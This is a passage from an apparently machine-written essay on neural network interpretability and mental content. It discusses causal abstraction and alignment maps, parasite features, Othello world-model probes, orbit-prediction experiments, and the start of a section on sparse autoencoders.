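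Evans's point works well against interpreting words as referring to rabbit parts, but it doesn't rule out Putnam's permutation. The permuted interpretation has the same number of objects, and two names refer to the same object under it exactly when they do under the original. Ruling it out requires something like naturalness or a causal link.

### Swapping activations

Interpretability researchers also have to choose between descriptions when they ask which algorithm a network uses. Many of them rely on *causal abstraction*, a theory on which a network implements an algorithm if changes inside the network have the same effects as matching changes to the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items and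 should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the second pair match and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂ and "no" otherwise.

Suppose a network takes the four items as numbers x₁ to x₄, and two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both neurons output zero when x₁ and x₂ match, and one outputs a positive number when they don't. These two neurons are therefore a good candidate for the vehicle of B₁.

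To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. For example, the base could be (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair match, so the answer is "no", and the source could be (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair don't match. The two neurons are at (0, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. The researcher runs the base again but sets the two neurons to (1, 0). The corresponding change in the algorithm sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 0, which changes the answer to "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", it passes this test. The network's *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

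Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. For example, one neuron might hold B₁ + B₂ and another B₁ − B₂, so that neither holds a variable by itself. Half their sum is B₁, though, and half their difference is B₂. A rule that converts activations into variables in this way is an *alignment map*, usually written φ. It has to be reversible, because each test now takes four steps:

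1. Run the network on the base and the source, and apply φ to both sets of activations.
2. Replace the part of the base's result that stands for the chosen variable with the same part of the source's result.
3. Apply φ in reverse to turn the mixture back into activations.
4. Let the rest of the network finish from there, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.

Researchers usually train φ, starting with an arbitrary map and adjusting it until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Geiger and others did this for a network trained on the matching task. No groups of neurons lined up with B₁ and B₂, but a rotation of the activations did.

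Another circuit from Geiger and colleagues illustrates a risk of training the map in this way. This circuit stores D₁, which is 1 if the first pair match, and D₂, which is 1 if the final answer is "yes". It computes D₂ in one step from all four inputs, without using D₁, and outputs D₂. Nothing in the circuit stores whether the second pair match, but one can work this out from D₁ and D₂, since the second pair match exactly when D₁ = D₂. So let φ turn (D₁, D₂) into a pair of numbers whose first member is D₁ and whose second is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise.

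With the same two inputs as before, the circuit stores (1, 0) for the base and (0, 0) for the source. The map turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the correct values of B₁ and B₂. Replacing the base's first mapped number with the source's gives (0, 0), and reversing the map gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The circuit then outputs "yes", as the algorithm does. The outputs also match for every other swap, so the accuracy is 100%, even though D₁ normally has no effect on the circuit's output.

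### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible almost everywhere. Take any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
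- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the remaining layers give it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

When these conditions hold, some alignment map gives an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The first four conditions are realistic for large language models, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet the second condition with random weights, if one ignores computer rounding.

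The proof builds the map layer by layer. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so one can choose φ so that each number it produces identifies the whole input. Suppose φ turns the base's activations into (0.31, 0.77) and the source's into (0.52, 0.18), with the first number standing for B₁. Only the source produces 0.52 as its first number, so anyone with a complete list of inputs and their numbers could look it up and find that B₁ = 0.

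Swapping the first number gives (0.52, 0.77), a mixture that no input produces. The reverse map can therefore send it to any activations that aren't already in use. The builder of the map works out what the algorithm would output, here "yes", and picks activations that make the rest of the network output the same. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Without a swap, the reverse map restores the original activations, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task.

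The map, like Putnam's permuted predicates, can be adjusted to fit the chosen description. In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

### Fitting untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could, using maps of different complexity. The simplest maps compared the algorithm's variables with groups of neurons. Linear maps could also rotate the activations, and the most flexible maps were reversible neural networks.

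The experiment on the matching task used a small network with three layers. With a linear map, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence that the network no longer keeps the variables there. The drop disappeared with a flexible map. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

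The second task was *indirect object identification*. In one example, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text breaks off as Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it answers with the name in the other position. Swapping in the variable's value from a text where the giver is named first should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

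The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They could match the algorithm with 100% accuracy to Pythia models with random weights, at every size they tried. This result doesn't follow from the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

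It would be absurd to say that the untrained models keep track of who gave the mango to whom. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) offers a useful rule for such cases. If an auditor supplies the device that reads meanings from a system's states, that device and its interpretation are part of the measuring instrument. Evidence that the system itself uses the interpretation must come from the system's own mechanisms. Here the researchers trained the map on correct answers, so the map could learn the task even though the model had not learned it.

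Two other findings are more encouraging. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became sufficient. Maps with one or two layers eventually fitted it perfectly. Linear maps came close only once training had finished, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. So the complexity of the map needed does give some information about the model. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low, because it had learned to handle particular names and not the order of names in general.

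The theorem's "any" also overstates what researchers can do in practice. One algorithm for the matching task copies the first item and then computes the answer. No map got much above 50% for this algorithm, probably because even the most flexible maps weren't powerful enough.

### Counting the explanations

Limiting the alignment map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They only checked which neurons could stand for which true-or-false variables, without using flexible alignment maps.

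Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute it. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first, and accept either case.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 parts of it that could each compute the function perfectly without the rest. The parts averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical operations, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps would give the right results. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

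The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it involves one more neuron. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several might be equally good for predicting and controlling a network. That seems fine for an engineer who wants to change a network's output, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what a state represents, because two of these explanations can give different contents to the same neuron.

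### Natural properties and linear maps

Most researchers avoid the trivial results by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. Like Lewis's appeal to naturalness, this rules out contrived correspondences in advance, but the justification is different. Lewis ranks properties of the world, and his ranking is supposed to hold no matter who is interpreting what. A linear map is simple relative to the network, since each layer begins, more or less, by multiplying activations by a table of weights and can therefore pick out a linear combination of them in one step. Geiger and colleagues consider linearity a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily read.

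A linear map is also too weak to carry out much of an algorithm, so when it succeeds, more of the credit should go to the network. These are good reasons, but whether networks store their variables linearly is an empirical question. Some small networks clearly don't. One type that learned to repeat sequences of symbols stored each symbol's position in the size of the activations. The evidence for language models is harder to classify. They arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a nonlinear representation, while Geiger and colleagues treat it as linear but with more than one dimension. Opinions about a network can also change, as they did when researchers found linear probes for the board in a network that plays Othello.

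Linear maps can mislead too. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female, but it connects to nothing later in the model, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can still make it look as if gender controls the verb.

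Let n be 1 when the model is set to produce a plural verb and −1 when it is set to produce a singular one. Let g be 1 for "woman" and −1 for "man". The map computes u = n + g and v = g, so its inverse gives n = u − v. "The man next to the counter" has n = −1 and g = −1, so u = −2 and v = −1. "The woman next to the counter" has n = −1 and g = 1, so u = 0 and v = 1. If a researcher swaps the woman's u into the man's sentence, u = 0 and v = −1, so n = 1 and the model now prefers "are" to "is". The map has carried information from a neuron the model never uses into a direction it does use.

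The researchers call such a combination a *parasite feature*, and they found examples in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One example, that English verbs agree with gender, is implausible, but another had looked plausible. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might do the same. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the researchers found a pair of directions that seemed to hold the carried one. Replacing the values along these directions with those from 18 + 11, which has no carry, could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

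They then deleted those directions from the model's activations. If the model needed them to carry digits, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that the directions could control the answer without being how the model normally gets it.

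Even a linear map that passes this test doesn't fully settle the content. In the mango task, the variable could mean "the giver is the person named second" or "the receiver is the person named first". With only two people, each is true whenever the other is, so the same activations and the same map fit both descriptions, and neither is obviously more natural. Limiting the map helps to identify the vehicle, but it doesn't distinguish between contents that are true in all the same test cases.

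### Control and prediction

Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects run every program. David Chalmers answered those arguments by requiring that an object have separate parts with the right causal relations, including in situations that never arise. The new theorem appears to hold even under such requirements.

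Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since each map gives a researcher a real way to control the network. They deny only that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what a system does in new situations. A child who really compares each pair and then compares the results should also succeed when arrows replace the pictures of faces, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". There would be no reason to expect this of a child who relied on a lookup table of faces.

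This seems a better basis for choosing maps than linearity alone, because one can check it. It also explains what was wrong with the map that failed on new names. Some evidence suggests that good maps meet this standard. In one study, variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

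Prediction can't rule out every rival interpretation, though, because Putnam's permuted interpretation makes the same predictions as the usual one in every situation. The researcher also decides which new situations to try, just as Ewert decided which shapes to show his toads.

### From structure to the world

Even if we know which algorithm a network uses, we can still ask whether its states represent anything outside the text. Some researchers have tried to answer this by finding structures in a model that mirror structures in the world. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for color words with a standard chart of how colors look to people. Words for similar colors tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest.

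Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match isn't enough. Matches are too easy to find, as Newman saw. A model's activations might also match the colors only because they match the text. People use words for similar colors in similar contexts, so the statistics of text have roughly the same structure as the colors.

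Following Nicholas Shea, Williams requires that the model *exploit* the match. Later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states, and the match must help explain the model's success at its task. An untrained model doesn't meet this standard because it has no success to explain.

There is some evidence that trained models meet the first half of it. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" partly by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". So the model seems to use a relation between its states, although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

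The second half depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word people would write. Williams thinks a model's training determines which task it has. The first stage of training, *pre-training*, rewards only predicting text. Many models then go through a stage in which people rate their answers, partly for truth, and Williams thinks this can give them the task of getting facts right.

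This is a sensible way to connect content to training, but it doesn't fully separate truth from human opinion. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". The same problem arose with the photographs of flies and pellets, where training rewarded agreement with people's labels.

Williams also proposes an experiment. Australia's capital is Canberra, but text probably mentions Australia more often with Sydney. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improves its performance. Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this with locations. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the model got worse at naming its country. But they didn't compare this with text statistics, so the result doesn't show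 which match the model exploits.

### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) think the history of the words a model produces may be enough for those words to refer to things. Their approach doesn't depend on the model's internal structure.

In one example, Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano fits Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would refer to nobody.

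Hilary Putnam, whose permutation argument seems to make reference hard to determine, also provided some of the best evidence for this view. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have said and believed the same things about "water", but each community's word referred to its own liquid. If that's right, reference depends on more than what is in speakers' heads and how their words relate to one another.

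Language models learn from text that people wrote, and much of that text has the right kind of history. If a model belongs to the speech community in the way that Luke does, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, whether or not anything inside the model mirrors his life. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong. Perhaps a speaker must at least intend, without thinking about it, to use a name as others do. Ants have no such intention and children presumably do, but it is hard to tell whether models do.

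*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this point. A speaker can intend to refer to water without knowing what water is made of. So the examples of Luke and the distant planet show that a speaker doesn't need much knowledge, but they don't show that a speaker can do without intentions. The examples can't answer this fair objection, because everyone in them has ordinary human intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language entirely from a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer, which suggests that direct contact with the world isn't necessary. But Izzy is also a person, so this case doesn't show that a speaker can do without intentions either.

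The appeal to history separates trained models from untrained ones, which perfect accuracy on an alignment test could not do. A model with random weights that happened to print "Peano" would be in much the same position as the ants, because no text about Peano had shaped it.

The history of a word's use is less informative about the activations inside a model than about the words it produces. When a trained model answers "Warsaw", the word may refer to the city because of how generations of people have used it. But the activations that produced the answer have never been part of a public language, and they might track the city or only the words that tend to appear near its name. Researchers who want to attribute content to those activations still have to intervene on them.

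## A network that plays Othello

The best-known interventions of this kind come from a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves, then searched its activations for a representation of the board. Their inventory had three entries for each square: black, white and empty. A year later, other researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" and found a much simpler structure in the same network.

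### Looking for a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and black goes first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. The trapped discs then change color.

The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose black opens with C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps D4 and turns it white. White now has C4, D4 and E4, and black has C5, D5 and E5. Black can then play on any of the five squares from B3 to F3.

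The network is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to make legal moves but not good ones. They didn't give it the rules, a picture of a board, or the information that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this accuracy, because a copy trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

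They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A *linear* probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest total. A *nonlinear* probe has an extra layer, so it can do some of the computation itself. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
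| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe in this experiment might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. The column for random weights shows that the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network. This partly answers the worry, since training must account for most of the probe's success on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

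To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. In the game above, suppose they change D4 from white to black just before black's second move. On the altered board, D3 is no longer legal, because it traps nothing, while B4 and F4 become legal. If the change had no effect on the network's predictions, it would still predict D3 and would miss B4 and F4, making three mistakes.

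Over 1,000 such cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions scored on the altered board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06. The network can't have learned its responses to those boards from examples.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. At the best layer, a linear probe with these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas accuracy with "black" and "white" never exceeded 75%.

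The game above shows how the color labels could hide a simple structure. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the network stores two numbers that a linear probe can read. The first, r, is 1 if the disc on D4 is mine and −1 if it is yours. The second, t, is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe for color computes ar + bt + c, where the weights a, b and c are learned in training, and classifies the disc as black if the total is positive and white if it is negative.

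| Moves so far | Next to move | D4 by color | D4 by player | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | black | mine | a + b + c > 0 |
| C5 | White | black | yours | −a − b + c > 0 |
| C5, C4 | Black | white | yours | −a + b + c < 0 |
| C5, C4, B3 | White | white | mine | a − b + c < 0 |

Adding the first two lines gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read r. The color is the product of r and t, and a nonlinear probe can learn to multiply them. So Li and colleagues' successful nonlinear probe may have been converting the network's labels into color labels.

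The score of 75% fits this explanation. Averaged over a full game, about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that always identified empty squares but guessed the color of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

The relative labels also suit the network's task. Black's C5 traps a white disc against a black one, and white's C4 traps a black disc against a white one. A rule based on color needs both patterns, along with information about whose turn it is. With relative labels, one pattern is enough, because both moves trap one of yours against one of mine. Pengi's designers chose labels like *the-bee-I-am-attacking* for similar simplicity, but nobody chose the labels for this network.

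### What the change of labels proves

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either set of labels into the other, so the new labels don't show that "black" and "white" were false descriptions. A researcher could keep the colors and get good linear probes by training one probe set for black's turns and another for white's. The finding therefore concerns the vehicle, or how the network arranges the information that both sets of labels carry.

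Interventions have not yet settled the choice of labels. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations at each layer. They got an average of 0.10 mistakes, close to the 0.12 that Li and colleagues got with color labels and a more complicated method. The simplicity of Nanda and colleagues' edit is some evidence for the relative labels, as is their finding that some parts of the network attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

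A better test would be an edit for which the two descriptions predict different results, such as reversing the signal for whose turn it is after the network has worked out the board, while leaving everything else alone. After C5 and C4, black can play anywhere from B3 to F3, while white could play anywhere from B6 to F6 if it were white's turn. The network's predictions should change to B6 through F6 if later layers use colors and check the turn, but stay the same if those layers use "mine" and "yours".

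Even "mine" can mean more than one thing. Nanda and colleagues defined it by counting steps, so that black is "mine" at odd steps and "yours" at even ones. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and passes don't appear in the list of moves. From then on, "the player about to move" and "the player whose turn it would be if nobody had passed" are different players. Researchers could compare these two descriptions by training and testing probes on games with passes, since the descriptions agree in all other games.

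Nanda and colleagues see the color labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", because labels that seem sensible to a person may not suit the network. They add that what counts as a natural label can depend on the observer. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. Whether the representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher lists.

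### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of a network's input:

- *Information:* the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show.
- *Use:* the network uses that information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher removes the information, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether performance gets worse.
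- *Misrepresentation:* the activations can be wrong about a particular input. They are wrong when they lead the rest of the network to treat the input as having a property it lacks.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim they define representation. Philosophers disagree about the third in particular. Yetman's four conditions, for example, leave it out.

The relative labels do well on all three. Linear probes can recover the information, and editing it changes the predicted moves. If an experimenter changes D4 from "yours" to "mine" after C5 and C4, the network should drop D3, because its activations now carry the wrong label for D4. D3 is still legal in the actual game. Nanda and colleagues replaced the information instead of removing it, so they didn't run Harding's test for use, but the network would be unlikely to change its moves in the right way without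 using the information.

The color labels work almost as well. A nonlinear probe can recover disc color from the activations, and edits guided by that probe change the network's moves. After the edit to D4, the activations are also wrong about color, since they indicate a black disc where there is a white one. As long as the network has correctly represented whose turn it is, any error about whose disc is on a square is also an error about the disc's color.

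The difference comes from a further restriction on which probes count. The test for use should remove the information in the form that later layers read, but nobody knows that form in advance. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and suggests counting only plausible ones. One suggested rule is that a plausible probe is linear, and another is that it is no larger than necessary. If only linear probes count, a single probe for color fails, which favors the relative labels. Harding treats both rules as provisional and leaves a full account of plausibility as an open problem.

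Without such a restriction, the information condition is too easy to meet, because the list of moves already determines the board. The unrestricted alignment maps that matched an algorithm to untrained language models have the same weakness.

### A board made of local rules

A person following a game updates the board after each move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for 60 moves, because each update would need its own step of computation. Instead, it has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

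In 2024, researchers who traced the network's neurons found that it seems to do this with many local rules. One neuron implements a rule about four squares in a row. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 already have discs, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The rule doesn't apply to similar rows elsewhere on the board. The neuron can also fire when the new disc has trapped nothing, and later layers then have to correct the error.

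Other neurons detect arrangements that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that together detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons usually had a small effect, lowering the probability of the relevant move by about 1.5 percentage points on average in the middle layers. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more general method.

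This is evidence against the idea that the network learned Othello's rules in the compact form that people use. It is weaker evidence against a representation of the board, because the network might use local rules to compute one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, to find neurons that follow rules. It still describes the network as first updating a model of the board and then using it to choose legal moves.

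That order doesn't always hold. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got every square right with the earliest layer at which the network's move predictions were right. From about the middle of the game, the move predictions were often right at an earlier layer, perhaps because a board with few empty squares allows shortcuts. But the network still used the board in the second half of the game, where edits left only 0.112 mistakes on average, compared with 1.988 without the edit.

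### Testing what a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study which assumptions shape how a network learns a new task from very little data, rather than how it stores the board. A network that had learned to process games in terms of boards should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board.

The researchers randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each Othello board, then further trained networks on 100 move lists labelled with the numbers of the resulting boards. They repeated this with 100 different assignments. One score measures how consistently a network gave the same answer to different lists that led to the same board. The other measures how well it distinguished between different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table compares networks of five designs, with and without earlier training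 to predict Othello moves.

| Design | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning Othello made four of the five designs, all but the transformer, more consistent about the same board, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. This is a poor result for networks whose top choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

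Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at separating boards that allow the same next moves and 0.625 at separating boards that don't. The other designs showed the same tendency. But 0.458 is well above chance, so legal next moves don't fully explain how the transformer separates boards.

The test from Vafa and colleagues can't distinguish the color labels from the relative ones. If two lists of moves lead to the same colored board, they have placed the same number of discs. Unless a player has passed, the same player is therefore next, and the relative labels match too. They count this as an advantage because their results don't depend on an arbitrary choice of notation. But it also means the test measures which situations a network treats as the same and doesn't determine what the network's states mean.

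### Orbits without Newton

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planets. It received 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and learned to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

In Newton's theory, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the transformer further to predict the strength of this force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same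 search found Newton's law every time.

BACON found Kepler's third law because its programmers had given it columns for distance and period. This transformer had no such columns, and its training did not require it to develop equivalents. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse. A network could predict a planet's next position from the size and shape of the ellipse and the planet's speed along it, much as Kepler could, without representing any force. The planets were also so light that their masses barely affected their paths, which makes the forces on them hard to infer.

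Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They included some correct forces from each test system in the training data and trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. That transformer also produced a wrong formula, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance. These results make it unlikely that the transformer had learned Newton's theory. They don't rule out that it had learned another general account of orbits, because the researchers tested it against Newton's inventory, not Kepler's.

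### The case for a model of the board

Defenders of the board model rely mainly on the interventions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that overhears a game of Othello and calls out legal moves. If you found two kinds of seeds near the crow, arranged in a grid matching your board, you would conclude that it was tracking the game. The comparison is persuasive, but the relative labels complicate it. A crow using such labels would have to swap nearly every seed after each move, keeping only those for discs that had just changed color. Someone who expected one kind of seed to mean "black" would find that the grid matched the board on one player's turns and reversed the colors on the other's.

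Some of Vafa and colleagues' own results also help the defenders. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves and then to identify which color had more discs reached 95.6% accuracy on the second task, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. It also did better on two other questions about the board. And a network may use the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. The interventions are better evidence of how the network predicts moves, and the new tasks are better evidence of how far its knowledge transfers.

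Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for a representation of the board without using probes for named variables. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. In the stricter version, they fitted the maps without information about which activations came from the same point in the same game. The aligned activations had similarities of 73 to 97%, depending on the pair of models, and squares next to each other on the board tended to have similar activations. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probe results.

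It does suggest that different models learn something in common, including which squares are neighbors. It is less clear that they share a representation of where the discs are. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games the top choice of models with so little training was illegal 27 to 38% of the time. Models could share a map of the squares without accurately representing the discs on them. The comparison also uses no labels, so even when two models match, someone has to interpret one of them to find out what either represents.

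### Choosing between inventories

Some evidence from these experiments favors an inventory of "mine" and "yours" over the alternatives. A simple probe can read these features in the trained network but not in an untrained one, and adding a single vector changes the moves as predicted. Edits would be more decisive where the inventories lead to different predictions, such as a reversed turn or a game with a pass. To compare a full board with a list of legal moves, a researcher could look for tasks that depend on discs that don't affect the next move, such as counting colors.

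A probe for a variable chosen in advance can't show that no other variable fits, or fits better. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also records which discs have just changed color, but only because they thought to train a probe for it. Accuracy scores for "black", "white" and "empty" would not have revealed this, and high scores would have given them less reason to look.

A probe also can't show that the network's tokens are about particular squares. Suppose we swap the letter and the number in every move, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4. This reflects the board in a diagonal, which leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. If we then say that the token "C5" stands for E3, and so on for the other squares, every probe keeps its accuracy and every edit has the same effect. Unlike Putnam's permuted blocks, the reflected squares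 keep their neighbors, so the new interpretation is just as natural as the old one.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with an internal model of the game. It lists the link between tokens and squares among the "bridge principles" that connect the network to Othello, and treats that link as a convention. For games that people played, one could appeal to history, since someone wrote "C5" after putting a disc on that square. The 20 million random games have no history beyond the program that generated them.

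Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same basic limitation as probes, which is that a researcher has to specify a world model before testing for it. They recommend that future work look for ways to construct the model automatically from the network's behavior.

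## Dictionaries of features learned from a model

*Sparse autoencoders* are a popular way to look for structure in a network without first choosing variables like "black" or "mine". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, called a *dictionary*, from millions of activations in a larger network. It is trained to rebuild each activation from just a few of these directions, or *features*. Researchers then look at what activates each feature and name it accordingly.

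The method addresses a problem with individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this happens because a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons. According to this *superposition hypothesis*, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly so that more of them fit. A dictionary with many more entries than the network has neurons might then recover the concepts separately.

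### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers, and processes it in two steps:

1. The *encoder* computes how strongly each feature fires: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ). Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset cᵢ.
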